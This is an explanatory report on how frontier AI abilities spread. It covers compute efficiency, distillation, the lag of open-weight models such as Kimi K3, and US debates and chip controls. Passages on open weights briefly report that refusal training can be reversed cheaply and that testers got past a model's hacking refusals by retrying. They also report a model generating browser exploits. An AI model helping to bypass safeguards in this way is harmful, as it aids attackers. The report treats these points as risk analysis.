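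A second difficulty is that g may not be the same for everyone. Researchers found that in a tiny training run of 10^15 FLOP, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM, an older network design, for the same result. At 3 × 10^16 FLOP it needed 26 times less. When they extended the trend to 10^23 FLOP, transformers and the other improvements they studied came out more than 20,000 times as efficient, though this extrapolates far beyond the experiments. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains how this could mislead people who measure progress from outside. They could credit a steady supply of new ideas for gains that come from one old idea, which helps more as developers train larger models.

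If that is right, the access effect is weaker for small developers than the table suggests. An individual with $10,000 can copy the newest methods but would gain less from them than a company running them on thousands of chips. Companies like Moonshot, which train at around 10^25 FLOP, should lose much less of this benefit.

Better data is probably the other large source of savings. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain each year would make the newer one about a million times as efficient. Epoch AI finds it implausible that algorithms alone could produce such a gain, because the two networks aren't that different. Over the same period, developers switched from training on barely filtered web pages to carefully selected text, much of it generated by other models for training.

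Moonshot says that its changes to architecture, training and data made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2, which came out a year earlier. This is close to the older estimates of g and well below Epoch AI's best guess. But the figure compares two of Moonshot's own models, and a developer can also save compute by learning from another developer's models.

### How far behind a follower should be

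The actors in the example have constant budgets, but most serious followers' budgets also grow, but from a lower level. To work out how far behind these followers should be, it helps to use effective compute, which is a developer's training compute multiplied by its algorithmic efficiency.

Suppose the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of E each year. The follower uses the same methods and grows at the same rate, but always has k times less compute. It matches one of the leader's models once growth has made up for the deficit. If that takes T years, then:

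E^T = k, so T = ln k / ln E

If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold, E = 4.5 × 3 = 13.5. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute is then ln 10 / ln 13.5 ≈ 0.88 years behind, or about 11 months. With Epoch AI's newer guess of g = 10, E is 45 and the lag is about seven months. The lag in months shrinks when the frontier moves faster, because the whole field gets through a tenfold increase sooner.

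The average gap between Chinese and American models on the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 is also seven months, according to Epoch AI, although it has ranged from four to fourteen. The match is probably partly luck, because training compute may not have grown 4.5-fold a year lately. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used only about three times as much training compute as GPT-4, which OpenAI released 29 months earlier, so compute grew about 1.6-fold a year between them. At that rate, with efficiency improving tenfold a year, the follower would be ten months behind.

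scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes two meanings of the gap. One is how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability, and the other is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's. In the formula they are equal, because everyone grows at a constant rate. If export controls slowed the follower next year, the second gap would be longer than the first, and nobody would see the difference in today's scores.

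The best open-weight models have recently done better than the formula predicts, with lags of three to four months on Epoch AI's index. Reversing the formula shows how large a compute deficit each lag implies:

| Observed lag | Implied deficit if E = 13.5 | Implied deficit if E = 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.9-fold | 2.6-fold |
| 4 months | 2.4-fold | 3.6-fold |
| 7 months | 4.6-fold | 9.2-fold |

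On the older estimate of efficiency, a lag of three or four months implies that the followers have about half as much compute as the leaders. In fact they have far less. Epoch AI calculates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Estimates for individual models show similar differences:

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI score |
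|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI, open-weight) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 141 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

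DeepSeek-V3.2 beats GPT-4 by 20 points with a fifth of the compute. This is impressive, but ordinary progress is more than enough to explain it. The models are 33 months apart, and even if training efficiency only tripled each year, V3.2's compute would achieve as much as about 20 times that amount did in 2023. All figures here are from Epoch AI.

The compute gap between Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 is harder to explain. K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, with about an eleventh of the compute. A tenfold yearly gain would have cut the compute needed by a factor of about three in that time, which leaves a factor of nearly four unexplained. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, so this pair alone is weak evidence. But Epoch AI is more confident about the compute behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the updated R1, and that gap is also larger than a tenfold yearly gain would explain.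 The updated R1 matched Sonnet's score three months later with an eighth of the compute.

The table is also a reason to doubt that Chinese researchers have a special talent for efficiency. OpenAI used about as much compute for gpt-oss-120b as DeepSeek and Moonshot did for their models, and its model scored only slightly below the updated R1. It seems that a leading firm can also make an efficient smaller model when it chooses to.

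### Better methods, borrowed methods and generous tests

One possible explanation is that a shortage of compute made the followers more inventive. Yutong Zhang, Moonshot's president, told the World Economic Forum in 2026 that the company could not simply scale up its compute, so it had to concentrate on fundamental research and efficiency (Fortune, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, 2026). DeepSeek has invented useful methods, including a way to compress the information a model stores about earlier text. A company with small training runs can also take more risks, since it loses less when a run fails.

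Epoch AI doubts that this makes up for much of a tenfold deficit. Testing an idea properly takes compute, and methods that work in small experiments often work less well in large ones. OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of compute, developed modern transformer language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Such firms can also pay researchers more. Early-career salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic are around twice DeepSeek's, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

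Copying an advance is easier than making it first. After Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, with little public information to go on. Several companies built reasoning models within months of o1. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* argues that this happens in a cycle: a leading lab makes an advance and moves ahead, then the others work out what it did and close the gap until the next advance. If so, the lag varies, and measuring it late in the cycle will make followers look closer to the leader than they usually are.

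No company following the leaders has to pay for all the research its model depends on, because employees carry methods with them when they change jobs and the followers publish much of their own research. According to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot's K3 uses DeepSeek's technique for compressing stored text and builds on DeepSeek's methods for dividing work among the parts of a mixture-of-experts network. Moonshot also published its own improvements.

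Copying is only a partial explanation, though. Even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leaders would keep advancing in the meantime. MiniMax and Z.ai still use more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying evidently hasn't removed their need for research. The leaders can also read the followers' papers, and a method that everyone adopts saves everyone compute but leaves the tenfold deficit unchanged.

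Benchmark scores may also understate how far behind the followers are. Developers can prepare a model for the kinds of task that benchmarks contain, and a test that the best models have nearly solved can't show how far ahead they are. Moonshot AI ran all of K3's published tests with its thinking time set to the maximum, and conceded that people would find K3 less good to use than the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. K3's preliminary score on the ECI put it about six months behind those two companies. thezvi expected K3 to perform somewhat worse in practice than on benchmarks.

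Tests of hacking ability also tend to show longer lags. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found open-weight models four to seven months behind, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months on its own index of such tasks. If efficiency improves tenfold a year and compute grows 4.5-fold, a seven-month lag implies a ninefold deficit in compute. That is close to the real deficit, so there would be little left to explain. With slower growth in compute, or a lag of three or four months, the followers must be saving compute in some way that the leaders are not.

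### Distillation

The most likely explanation is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model (the teacher) many questions or tasks, collects the answers, and trains its own model (the student) to produce similar ones. If the answers include the teacher's reasoning or the steps it took to fix a program, the student learns to imitate those too. The developer doesn't have to repeat the long trial and error that produced the teacher's abilities.

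Distillation could save a lot of compute even before chatbots. DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of Google's language model BERT with 3% as much training compute, not counting the compute spent on BERT, its teacher. Estimates of training compute for most other models also leave out the teacher, so distillation shows up in the statistics as improved algorithmic efficiency. Some of the tenfold yearly gain may therefore come from using less compute to copy existing models. A follower can use those savings to catch up, but they don't reduce the compute needed to build the next frontier model.

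DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and published their scores. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on AIME, a mathematics contest for school students, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 71.5 |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 |
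| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7 | 59.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 33.8 |

The middle-sized students kept most of the teacher's ability, but the smallest lost more than half of it. (R1 has 671 billion parameters in total, so the students are smaller relative to R1 than the second column suggests.) Epoch AI found that the saving in compute was several-fold on GPQA but a hundredfold or more on a set of mathematics problems. It tentatively concludes that, across a broad range of abilities, distillation can reduce compute several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

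That is about the size of the unexplained part of Kimi K2.5's result, though this doesn't prove that Moonshot used distillation to get it. Distillation also leaves the student model's developer with plenty of work. Training a model to carry out long tasks generally takes large-scale reinforcement learning, which requires a company to have its own practice environments and a lot of chips. Moonshot created 51.2 million isolated test computers while training and evaluating K3.

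### Accusations and replies

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek using its models' outputs to train a competitor. In early 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have obtained 100 billion tokens from its interactions with Claude, while distilling R1 is possible with about 4 billion. Nathan Lambert, who studies open-weight models, thought 100 billion would be enough to meaningfully improve a model's later training.

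DeepSeek has denied the most serious version of the charge. When *Nature* published DeepSeek's research on R1 in September 2025, the company's researchers said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They accepted that the underlying model had learned from web pages, some containing text written by other companies' AI. Moonshot attributes K3's gains to its architecture, training methods and data. It openly used distillation, but from its own models, training nine specialised models and then distilling them into one.

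Outsiders can check very little of this. *On Kimi K3* reports that the model occasionally claims to be Claude. This suggests distillation, but a model could also pick up that habit from Claude's answers on the public web. Some testers also found K3 worse at finding security flaws than they expected from how well it programs. One of them suggested that Claude refuses such requests, so a distiller would have no good answers to copy. That would fit the evidence, but so would a simple weakness in reasoning. thezvi thinks distillation is clearly part of the explanation for K3 but "nothing close to the whole story", which seems right given how much of K3's design Moonshot has published.

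American companies use distillation too. Fortune reports that the start-up Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate some of the early training data for its own model. Moonshot had published K2.5's weights, so Thinking Machines didn't have to get around any restrictions. Anthropic and OpenAI object to distillation of their own models because their terms forbid customers to use the outputs to build competing models.

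### Why distillation ties followers to leaders

A developer can distil only abilities that an existing model has. If the best model took 10^26 FLOP to train, distillation might let a rival match it with far less compute, but it wouldn't show the rival how to build a better one. Followers that rely on distillation will therefore tend to stay behind the leaders, however efficient they become. If the leaders slowed down, these followers would too, once they had learned what they could from existing models. A follower can avoid this by doing enough research of its own, and DeepSeek and Moonshot have both done some, but it then has to pay for the experiments that distillation let it skip.

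This dependence supports the idea that new abilities originate with a few developers, so governments that influence those developers also influence, with some delay, what others can build. But it also makes containment harder, because guarding a model's weights is not enough if a rival can learn much of what it needs by asking the model questions.

Leading companies can make distillation harder by keeping their strongest models for selected customers, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. They can also hide the model's reasoning or look for accounts that appear to be collecting training data. All of these measures have drawbacks. Withholding a model from everyone outside the company would prevent rivals from distilling it, but the company couldn't sell access to it.

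## How open-weight models spread frontier abilities

Distillation lets a rival learn from a model's answers, but the rival still has to train its own model. A developer that publishes its weights gives rivals the finished model. The containment claim, that new abilities stay with their builders long enough to matter, therefore depends heavily on which developers publish their weights and how soon.

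### What publishing the weights does

An open-weight model is a set of files. Moonshot stores each of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters in about four bits, so the model takes roughly 1.4 terabytes and fits on a portable hard drive. A copy works as well as the original, and anyone who downloads the files can pass them on. The developer can't know how many copies exist or who has them.

A developer can't withdraw an open-weight model once others have downloaded it. In June 2026 the US government abruptly withdrew Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models over security concerns, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). It could do this because both models were closed. If the Chinese government gave Moonshot a similar order, Moonshot could shut down its own service, but downloaded copies of Kimi K3 would still work.

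AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, points out that publishing a model's weights permanently removes most of the developer's defences against misuse. The developer can no longer monitor use, screen requests, ban users, or repair a safeguard that someone has bypassed. Before release, it can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can reverse that training, as the $200 experiment on Llama 2 showed. Retraining isn't always necessary, since DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks and the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

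Moonshot published K3 under its own licence. Licence terms can influence a company with assets and a reputation to lose, but Moonshot can't enforce them against people it can't identify.

### What it takes to run a very large model

People who have the files still need hardware to run the model. K3's mixture-of-experts network uses only 16 of its 896 parts for each token, but the selection changes from token to token, so a fast system has to keep all 896 in its chips' memory. An Nvidia H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so 18 of them could store K3's weights with almost no room left for the text it is processing. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 linked chips.

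Renting 64 chips would cost about $3,000 a day at $2 per chip per hour, the rate DeepSeek assumed when it calculated the cost of V3, though the newest chips are more expensive. Most individuals couldn't afford this, but a university, a medium-sized company or a successful criminal group could. Sixty-four chips is close to the few dozen that Sastry and colleagues expected a single copy to need.

Users who can't run a model this size can pay a hosting company for each token, or choose a smaller model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reported that the best model that ran on a single server scored ten points below the top of Artificial Analysis' index, and the best that ran on one graphics processor scored 23 points below. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the frontier within a year, so hardware delays the spread of an ability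 to individuals but doesn't prevent it.

Running a model reliably also takes skill. In a survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, projects with open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than those with closed models. Of the 1,411 developers who answered a question about obstacles, 27% named infrastructure costs and about a quarter named maintenance. These difficulties matter less to someone who needs the model to work only once.

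### The launch of Kimi K3

Moonshot announced K3 on 17 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights within ten days. It was the largest open-weight model so far. The previous largest Chinese models, Meituan's LongCat-2.0 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, had 1.6 trillion parameters each. Moonshot conceded that K3 was weaker overall than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but reported that it beat the other models it tested. Some of the results on Moonshot AI's model card are:

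| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (research on the web) | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 84.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 88.3 | 88.0 | 88.8 | 84.6 |
| FrontierSWE (software engineering) | 81.2 | 86.6 | 71.3 | 66.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools (expert questions) | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 | 49.8 |
| CritPt (research-level physics) | 23.4 | 28.6 | 32.3 | 20.9 |

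K3 did best on web research and programming. On the expert questions it was well behind Fable, and even Opus 4.8 beat it. It was also behind both leaders on physics. Independent rankings also varied by task. The Straits Times reported that Arena.ai placed K3 first at building web interfaces and Vals AI placed it second overall. Artificial Analysis rated it as comparable to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

Within 48 hours of K3's launch, demand had pushed Moonshot's computing cluster close to its limit, according to TechNode's *Kimi K3 overwhelms capacity just days after launch* (2026). The company therefore stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions and reserved its chips for existing customers. If K3 had been a closed model, its spread would have depended on how quickly Moonshot could get more chips, and American export controls make them harder to get.

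Publishing the weights let other companies provide the chips. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, that an open-weight developer can reach customers through data centres that hosting companies around the world have already paid for, without building its own. Chan expected large American platforms such as Databricks to offer K3. Moonshot earns less from customers who use other hosts, but it can still sell subscriptions and access to its own service, and it gains influence when its model is widely used.

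Many developers choose open-weight models. In August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. Mozilla, which reports these figures, notes that they cover only traffic through OpenRouter. They leave out requests sent directly to OpenAI or Anthropic.

### How far behind open-weight models are

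The containment claim can hold even if abilities eventually spread, so it matters how long they take to spread. The usual measure is the capability lag, the time from when a closed model first reaches a score to when an open-weight model first matches it.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag at release by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well. The scores come from Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic had reached the same level with Claude Fable 5.1. On 3 December, 29 days later, K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, so its lag had grown to 93 days. It scored 337, against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2.

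Other measures give lags of up to ten months:

| What the comparison covers | Date or period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Average, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Average, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Length of task a model can complete | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Nine public benchmarks | 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
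| AISI's hacking tests | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI's index of hacking ability | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Progress Index, Kimi K3 | At release, July 2026 | 95 days |
| Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | At release / 3 December 2026 | 64 / 93 days |
| Progress Index, Amazon's Ergo | At release / 3 December 2026 | 175 / 177 days |

Mozilla calculated the task-length figure from tests by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Ergo, which Amazon published on 1 December, had reached the level of Claude Fable 5, released in June.

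Some of the differences come from timing. An open-weight model's lag is shortest on the day it is released, and it grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better one. Suppose developers publish a new best open-weight model every three months, and each is two months behind on release. The lag grows from two months to five before the next release, so it averages three and a half. Epoch AI averages over every day in its period, which is one reason its figures are higher than the 64 days for K3.1 Pro. The lag also depends on which date counts as the release. Customers could use K3 through Moonshot's service about ten days before its weights were due, so its lag would be shorter if Raschka had used the announcement date.

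The measured lag also depends on what counts as a match. Epoch AI repeatedly resamples its benchmark results to estimate how uncertain each score is. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up if the model beats the closed one in at least 5% of those samples, so a slightly worse model can still qualify. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score instead, the average lag for early 2026 rose from four months to six. The three-month average for the earlier period, published in October 2025, corresponded to about seven points on the index, and the four-month average for early 2026 corresponded to eight.

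Different benchmarks can also give very different results. On Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024, roughly matching OpenAI's GPT-4o. SemiAnalysis averaged four benchmarks and found that open-weight models did not match GPT-4o until DeepSeek released V3 that December, more than seven months after GPT-4o came out. Lambert (2026) warns in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that treating the gap as a single distance hides which abilities the models have.

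Estimates of the lag differ most between public and private benchmarks. Developers can prepare a model for the kinds of task in a public test, or accidentally leave the answers in its training data. Private benchmarks avoid much of this, but they may exaggerate the lag. Testers often run Chinese open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a model can perform worse if the host has set it up badly.

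The measured lag also depends on the type of hacking test. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model at its release, but that it was still significantly less capable than the best closed American models. AISI found it four months behind on short tasks that test a particular skill, and up to seven months behind on attacks against a whole simulated network. AISI estimates that the 32-step attack on the largest network would take a human expert about 20 hours. It gives the longer lag less weight because it has few such networks and because a model may get stuck through bad planning rather than a lack of hacking skill.

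All these figures leave out closed models that nobody outside the company has tested. Companies often use models internally before selling them. If a company has a model for two months before releasing it, an open-weight model that is four months behind the public version is six months behind the company. Public lags are therefore a poor guide to a company's private lead, but they measure how long an ability is on sale before people can download it.

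#### The prediction for 3 December

Dborin, writing in *Prediction* in June 2026, noticed that open-weight models' lag on Artificial Analysis' main index had been shrinking since the summer of 2024. A straight line through the data reached zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin then repeated the calculation for all 18 benchmarks available from Artificial Analysis and found that the average lag was almost flat, at just under five months. Much of the apparent catching-up came from programming, where the lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two. The lag on most other benchmarks had grown moderately.

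On 3 December, Raschka's measure gave 93 days. Dborin's second calculation was the better guide, and the other evidence also shows no steady trend. AISI's estimate of the lag in cyber abilities fell from six to ten months in 2025 to four to seven months in 2026, while Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag rose slightly. On both public and private benchmarks, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and has since widened.

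The private benchmarks and the hacking tests are a better guide to containment than K3.1 Pro's 64 days, because they measure abilities closer to those that worry governments. They suggest that a leading developer's new abilities usually appear in downloadable models within four to ten months of going on sale. The developer can make money from them in that time, but a government has little time to write a law.

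### The case for publishing weights

Researchers need a model's weights to study the calculations behind its answers, because a closed service shows them only the output. AISI warns about open-weight models but uses them in its own research on model transparency. Academic groups can also repeat one another's experiments on a fixed set of weights, whereas a company can change or retire a closed model mid-project.

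Researchers can't learn everything about a model from its published weights, though. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Krywko that people often confuse open weights with open source, which should let outsiders study how the developer made the model. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none provided the training-data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. A researcher who wants to know why K3 sometimes claims to be Claude can examine its weights but not its training data.

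Users also gain independence. They can run a model without sending confidential data to its developer, adapt it to their own needs, and keep using it for as long as they like. The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos in June showed that foreign customers who rely on a closed model can lose access because of a decision in Washington. Mozilla gives examples of communities that wanted to own their technology, such as a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market for such software. A Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code.

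This independence is limited, because people who download K3 can keep it forever but have to wait for Moonshot or someone else to publish a better model. Meta left users of its Llama models in this position when it kept Muse Spark closed. The Māori and Swiss projects avoided the problem by training their own models, at a scale far below the frontier.

The political argument for open-weight models is that they give customers an alternative to a few powerful companies. If AI does a growing share of the world's work and three companies own all the good models, those companies can decide who may use them, for what, and at what price. A government that controls the companies can do the same. Open-weight models are also often much cheaper. AISI estimated that a long attempt to break into one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the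 DeepSeek model got less far.

This argument is also a response to the worry that an authority that controls computing power might abuse that control, since it can't stop people from using a model they already have. But open weights spread the ability to use a model much more than the ability to build one, which still requires a large cluster. The owners of large data centres can also serve the biggest models most cheaply.

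Defenders can use the same models as attackers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Defenders may also prefer models that don't refuse to discuss hacking.

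### The case against

The main objection is that mistakes can't be undone once the weights are published. Developers and governments test models before release, but they don't find everything. If users discover that a closed model can help with a serious attack, its developer can block those requests the same day, while the developer of an open-weight model can only warn people. The problem can also get worse over time, because somebody may find a way to get more out of the same weights years after the developer tested them.

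Software makers sometimes publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. An attacker can study the fix, work out which flaw it repairs, and attack people who still have the old version. In an October 2026 experiment by Epoch AI, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 produced such attacks for six releases of Firefox, even though Epoch AI had just found the model to be six to seven months behind the closed frontier on hacking. The attacks needed only one click from the victim and cost roughly $1,000 each to produce.

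A delay of that length doesn't make a model safe if the danger begins at a fixed level of ability. For some attackers, an older open-weight model may be more useful than the best closed one. When Moonshot tested Claude Fable 5 on a set of long programming tasks, 35% of the tasks triggered fallbacks, in which the service switches to a less capable model. K3 scored 42 and Fable scored 35, though Moonshot acknowledged that the fallbacks may have lowered Fable's score. Criminals seeking prohibited help from Fable would face similar interruptions, which they could avoid by running K3 on rented chips.

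Critics also doubt that defenders benefit as much as attackers do. Papadatos, who opposes publishing models with dangerous abilities, told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, whereas a hospital can't replace its computer systems that quickly. The Firefox result supports this, since the attack works only because users receive fixes slowly. Software makers could partly remedy that by publishing the fix and the update together. There is no comparable remedy if a model helps someone make a biological weapon, so even a good record in cybersecurity would be weak evidence about the risk of publishing a model with strong biological abilities.

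Supporters of openness reply that critics should count only the additional risk. If criminals already have a model that is just as good, publishing another one changes little. This is a good defence of most open-weight releases, because most are weaker than a model that people can already download. It doesn't apply to the few that are stronger than any earlier open-weight model, such as K3 and K3.1 Pro. These gave the public abilities previously available only through services with safeguards, so by the same reasoning they carried most of the additional risk.

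The benefits of openness depend less on having the newest model. A year-old model is good enough for most research into how models work and for a lot of ordinary business use. A developer could therefore publish its most capable model after a delay, which would preserve much of the value of openness and give everyone else time to prepare. But a delay would help competition less, since customers who need the best model would still have to go to the closed developers. Followers would also lose the publicity and influence that they publish their models to get, so few are likely to choose a delay voluntarily.

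### Who keeps weights closed

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models closed, mainly because they make money by selling access, though they also cite safety. OpenAI and Google also publish weaker open-weight models, in the gpt-oss and Gemma families. Meta moved away from openness in 2026, but other American companies chose it, including Amazon with Ergo and Thinking Machines with Inkling, its first model, released in July.

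Not all Chinese companies are committed to openness. Alibaba has published the weights of many Qwen models, but Epoch AI lists Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through a service. Publishing suits a company that is trying to attract users and can't serve them all itself. If Moonshot took the lead and had enough chips, it would have a stronger commercial reason to keep its next model closed.

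Keeping weights closed contains an ability only until another developer catches up and publishes its weights. For a leading American developer in late 2026, that delay was somewhere between two and ten months. This gives the leaders a reason not to publish, because theirs are the models that would give the public new abilities. It also means they can't contain an ability on their own.

### The American debate about Chinese models

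American officials had considered acting against Chinese open-weight models before K3. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2025 the Commerce Department circulated draft rules that would have used its supply-chain powers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, officials also drafted an executive order to make American companies liable for security breaches involving Chinese models they hosted. Colleagues who feared that regulation would slow innovation stopped these efforts. By July 2026 some of those colleagues had left the White House, and K3 gave supporters of a ban a new argument.

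Senior officials then spent weeks discussing what to do. The options included sanctions, a trade blacklist, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises reporting by The New York Times. Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser, and David Sacks, an outside adviser, argued that a ban would give the leading American laboratories a monopoly.

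Much of the technology industry also objected. *Nvidia (NASDAQ: NVDA) And Tech Giants Push For Open-Weight AI* (Prior, 2026) describes an open letter in which 25 companies argued that American leadership in AI depends on open models. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions on Chinese open-weight models* points out that their motives were partly commercial. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models, and many of the letter's supporters wanted to weaken OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI signed the letter, but The New York Times reported that it and Anthropic were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese models, which were putting pressure on their prices.

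The administration responded in late July by defending open-weight models while accusing Moonshot of distilling a model from Anthropic, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Treating copying separately from openness would let it punish particular Chinese companies without restricting American ones. The White House's voluntary AI framework for developers left out open models. One lobbyist told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

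By mid-October the government had not put any of the Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List, its main trade blacklist, over the distillation allegations. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a narrower response that combines restrictions on government purchases, support for American open-weight models, and technical defences by the companies. Anthropic, for instance, stopped users from editing the record of a conversation in ways that could help them extract Claude's reasoning.

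Few people can run K3 at home, so a ban that covered American cloud companies would have made it harder to use in the United States. But the ban would mostly have affected law-abiding customers, and it would not have applied to copies on servers abroad or stopped people from running smaller models on a single machine.

Raschka's figures give a rough upper limit on what a perfect ban on Chinese open-weight models could have achieved. If all of those models had disappeared on 3 December 2026, Ergo, which Amazon had published two days earlier, would still have been available. The lag would have risen by at most 84 days, from 93 to 177. The gain could have been larger before Ergo's release, so an American company had just reduced the value of a ban.

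## Chinese developers and the limits on their chips

The American government could have restricted who hosts Kimi K3, but it had no say in whether Moonshot trained or published the model. The leading Chinese developers are few and easy to find, since Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai all release models under their own names. But the Chinese government regulates them under its own AI rules. If the reach claim means that the governments worried about AI can give orders to whoever builds it, it fails for all of these companies.

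The United States and its allies do have power over the chips these companies want, and since 2022 that has been their main way of influencing AI development in China.

### How a shortage of chips should slow a developer

Some American controls cover finished AI chips, and others cover the machines and parts that Chinese factories would need to make their own. American law applies directly to the American companies, chiefly Nvidia, that design most of the world's AI chips. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but it uses American technology, and the US government claims authority over foreign products made with that technology.

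Chinese factories can't buy ASML's most advanced lithography machines, which print very fine patterns in a single pass. With older machines they have to print some layers several times, which is slower and ruins more chips. High-bandwidth memory is another bottleneck, because three companies, two South Korean and one American, make almost all of it. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, so developers prefer Western chips when they can get them.

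These controls can't easily prevent a single large training run. Suppose that an H100 sustains 400 trillion operations per second during training, about 40% of its maximum. On the higher of the two estimates for Kimi K3, Moonshot could have trained the model on 20,000 such chips in 45 days (3.9 million seconds):

20,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 3.9 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

That is between 1% and 2% of the AI chips in China. A shortage should do more harm to the rest of a developer's work than to its final training runs. Experiments take far more computing than those runs, and serving customers takes a lot of chips too. A company that is short of chips will probably protect its next big training run, because without a new model it soon has little to sell. It will instead try fewer ideas, test them at a smaller scale, or turn customers away.

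The effects also take time to appear, because a company that can't buy new chips still has its old ones. If the world's total AI compute keeps tripling each year, a company whose compute stays the same will have a third of its original share after one year and a ninth after two.

### From October 2022 to the withdrawn diffusion rule

The US government's early controls covered chipmaking equipment and particular companies, such as Huawei, which was put on the trade blacklist in 2019. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of all chips that exceeded certain limits on both computing speed and the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia therefore made the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links, and DeepSeek trained V3 on it.

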